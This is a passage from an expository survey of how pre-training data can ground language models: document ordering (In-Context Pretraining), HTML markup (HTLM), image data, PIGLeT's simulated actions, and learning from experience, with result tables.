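On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two documents, similar wording gave almost none of the benefit of hyperlinks. That comparison favours hyperlinks, because HotpotQA's creators built many of the questions from pairs of linked Wikipedia articles. On TriviaQA, similar wording gave most of the benefit. The average gain shrank with model size, from 4.1 points for the smallest model to 2.5 for one with 340 million parameters.

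Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) placed related documents together without using links, which many collections lack. Their method, In-Context Pretraining, changes only the order of the training data.

1. Turn the first 512 tokens of each document into a vector, and find the ten documents with the most similar vectors.
2. Delete near-duplicates.
3. Find a path that visits every document once and moves to a similar document wherever possible.
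4. Join the documents in that order and cut the result into windows of 8,192 tokens.

Solving step 3 exactly is infeasible for 235 million documents, so the team always moved to the most similar unvisited neighbour and started again elsewhere when none was left. Step 2 turned out to be essential, since a model can simply repeat a near-copy that appears earlier in its window. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 7.3 on Wikipedia with step 2 and 8.3 without it, no better than the 8.2 it had with documents in random order.

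In their illustration, one page says that FIFA set the 2022 World Cup prize at $42 million. If an earlier page in the window says that the prize had never exceeded $10 million, the model can predict that the next words will call it the highest so far. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 300 billion tokens:

| Test | Random order | Related documents together |
|---|---|---|
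| Reading comprehension, average of six tests | 37.6 | 43.2 |
| Natural Questions, from memory | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Natural Questions, with Wikipedia passages supplied | 28.5 | 32.2 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 49.3 | 48.0 |
| TriviaQA, with Wikipedia passages supplied | 48.1 | 51.6 |

The model became better at using documents in its window, but no better at recalling facts without them. Shi and colleagues think it memorised less. That would make sense, because storing a fact is less useful when it already appears on an earlier page in the window.

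Shi and colleagues computed relatedness from the documents' own words, so their ordering strengthens relational grounding, between words and other words, but adds no record of circumstances. A hyperlink does add one, because it records somebody's choice to link two documents. Either method could still help with context indirectly. If the barbecue notice shared a window with the University of Montana's notice of the surrounding festival, the model could learn which event the class belonged to. This works only if the model can use one document to predict the next, so a mask like the one Llama 3's developers tested would remove the benefit.

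### The page's own markup

HTML marks which words are a title, a heading or a table cell. Aghajanyan, Okhonko and colleagues (2021) kept some of this markup in *HTLM*. They took BART, a model with about 400 million parameters that had been trained on plain text, and trained it further on 23 terabytes of simplified web pages. To simplify the pages, they removed scripts, styling, page headers, footers and forms, which made up 94% of a page's characters on average. The model learned to restore stretches of text and markup that the team had blanked out.

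Markup then provides a new way to prompt the model. To get a summary, the team put an article in the body of a mock web page and left the title blank for the model to fill in. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. On Gigaword, a news dataset, HTLM scored 31.6, compared with 23.4 for PEGASUS, a model designed for summarising. On longer news articles, the scores were 38.5 and 32.9. However, Gigaword's reference summaries are headlines, so the test is almost the same task as filling in a page title.

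HTLM's advantage was much smaller on tests that look less like web pages. After fine-tuning, it scored 90.3 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 89.9 for BART. Even that difference might come from the extra training, because Aghajanyan and colleagues didn't train a control model on the same pages as plain text.

Markup can carry document context. HTLM was trained on simplified HTML. When the team gave it a news item and its headline and had it add the HTML, it produced a page title ending in "The Washington Post". It had evidently learned that news pages name their publisher in the title, though this doesn't show that it could identify the right publisher. But the simplification, as the paper describes it, discards most of the context in a page's code. It keeps only the "class" and "id" attributes of each element, so it deletes link targets, image addresses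 and any publication date in a "meta" tag. It also removes footers, where many sites name their owner.

### Images

A picture can link a word to what the thing it names looks like, which is the perceptual part of sensorimotor grounding. It is hard to test whether pictures improve a model's language, because image collections come with captions and articles. A model trained on them therefore also gets more text.

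Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, separated the two. They trained pairs of models from scratch on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text and 75 billion tokens of web images with their accompanying text. One model in each pair received the images. The other received meaningless filler of the same length in their place, and everything else was identical. Both models learned only to predict text. The largest pair used 3 billion parameters for each token, and these are its scores on tests that contained no images:

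| Test | Trained with filler | Trained with images |
|---|---|---|
| General language, average of 15 tests | 45.75 | 46.33 |
| Spatial reasoning, average of six groups of tests | 39.87 | 44.25 |
| Planning how to stack blocks | 21.0 | 27.6 |

Training on images instead of filler made almost no measured difference to general language performance. The image-trained model scored 4.3 points higher on questions about social situations and 4.2 points lower on a set of reasoning problems. At 590 million parameters, the model trained with filler had the higher average. Loss on ordinary text never differed by more than about 0.13% between the two conditions, and the average difference was almost zero.

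The spatial tests used only words, for example to describe a route through a maze. The 4.4-point lead on them probably overstates the benefit, because it comes from the end of a single training run and the scores fluctuated a lot. Over the 13 saved versions of the largest models, the lead averaged about 1.9 points, and in three of them the model trained with filler was very slightly ahead. The gains were steadiest for locating objects, following routes and planning, and close to zero on average for geometry and everyday physics.

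In the block-stacking test, each model made four attempts at 491 problems. The model trained with filler produced 1,121 plans that followed the rules but didn't build the right tower, and most of these plans were too short. The image-trained model produced 523 such plans, but it broke the rules about twice as often, usually by trying to pick up a block that had another one on top. Training on images may have helped the model represent the finished tower, but it didn't make the model better at ordering the moves.

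Filler is unusual training data, so a comparison with text-only training is also useful, and the same group had made one a few months earlier. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the ordinary text at 250 billion tokens and added different amounts of image data. General text scores stayed about level, and scores on mazes and maps described in words rose. However, training on the images took extra computation, and the paper estimates that a model trained with them would need 4.7% to 16.9% more computation to reach the same loss on ordinary text, depending on the amount of image data. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) also reports that adding as much multimodal data as text barely changes performance on text.

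Language seems to help vision more than vision helps language. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, a 2026 study of how training on one kind of data affects performance on another, held visual data at 50 billion tokens and increased text from zero to 200 billion. Scores improved steadily on every measure of visual understanding. By contrast, training a model to generate images had no clear effect on its other abilities.

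Images therefore supply some of the information that people leave out of their writing, mostly about how things are arranged in space. They supply much less document context. For example, one station's copy of the barbecue notice includes a stock photograph of grilling, which could show a model what a barbecue looks like, but not that the class took place in 2016.

Many current models use images, though often only after they have learned from text. According to Wu and colleagues, the dominant method joins a separately trained image-processing network to a finished language model, then continues training on both images and text. They include Kimi K2.5, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among the models built this way. The text stage of such a model is ordinary pre-training, so Feng and colleagues' complaint about missing context still applies to it.

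### Actions and their consequences

Images show how objects look, but not what happens when somebody drops them. In *PIGLeT*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used a simulated house to teach a model how actions change objects. A scripted agent did household tasks in the house, and the team collected 280,000 records of the changes. Each record listed 42 attributes of an object, such as its temperature and whether it was broken, before and after an action.

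A network with 17 million parameters learned to predict the "after" list from the "before" list and the action. The team then connected it to a language model with 117 million parameters, using only 500 records that people had described in English. In the main test, PIGLeT was given the objects' attributes and a sentence such as "The robot throws the vase", and had to predict each object's attributes after the action. The table shows the percentage of objects for which each model got all the attributes right.

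| Model | All objects | Types in the English examples | Types not in the English examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that nothing changes | 25.5 | 29.9 | 24.0 |
| T5, with 11 billion parameters | 64.2 | 79.5 | 59.1 |
| PIGLeT | 81.1 | 83.8 | 80.2 |

PIGLeT's advantage over T5, a much larger text model, was greatest for types of object that were missing from the English examples. But T5 was trained only on the 500 records with English descriptions, not the other 280,000. The comparison shows that the additional records were valuable, but not that a text model would have failed to learn from them.

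To isolate what the language model had learned from reading, the team trained another version after deleting every sentence that named one of the 30 types of object missing from the English examples. The deleted text included more than 20,000 mentions of mugs. This version still predicted what would happen to mugs with about 80% accuracy, but across the 30 types it scored about 7 points lower than the version that had read about them. A model can thus learn much of what a word stands for from records of actions, and can learn more from reading.

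PIGLeT's sensorimotor grounding is limited. It received lists of each object's attributes, including its name, but no sights or sounds. A script chose the actions, and PIGLeT only learned to predict their results. In this respect it resembles the network in Coelho Mollo and Millière's thought experiment, which learns from recordings of other people's lives.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that agents should learn mainly from their own experience. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. They think that human data can produce only limited progress, and that further progress needs a source of data that improves as the agent does. They predict that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems" (quoted in TechTalks, *Are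 we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?*, 2025).

The difference from pre-training is visible in what each method optimises. Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters θ to increase the expected reward:

J(θ) = Σ p(τ | θ) · R(τ), summed over every possible episode τ

An episode τ is a sequence of actions and observations, and R(τ) is the reward it earns. Pre-training text is fixed before training begins, but in reinforcement learning the model's parameters θ also affect which episodes occur. The agent therefore gets evidence about the consequences of its own mistakes, which no existing text can contain. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, this could also supply referential grounding, because training would favour internal states that lead to success in the world.

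One reply, which follows from Coelho Mollo and Millière's view of text, is that writing already records other people's experience. Text is also far more plentiful than records like PIGLeT's. PIGLeT's 280,000 records, with two objects in each, contain about 47 million attribute values, while FineWeb alone has about 300,000 times as many tokens. Writers also describe rare and dangerous events that nobody would want an agent to learn about by trial and error.

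How well this reply works depends on the subject. In mathematics, a proof checker can grade as many attempts as a computer can produce, so experience may well outgrow the written record. Housework is harder because a robot learns slowly and breaks things, and a simulator contains only the physics that its programmers put in. Vases shatter in PIGLeT's simulated house because its programmers already knew that vases shatter, so even this experience is partly second-hand. An agent can learn about past events only from records, because it cannot now attend a barbecue class from 2016.

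In practice, developers combine the two sources. TechTalks cites DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, as evidence that reinforcement learning with a simple reward can greatly improve reasoning. But DeepSeek started from a base model already pre-trained on text.
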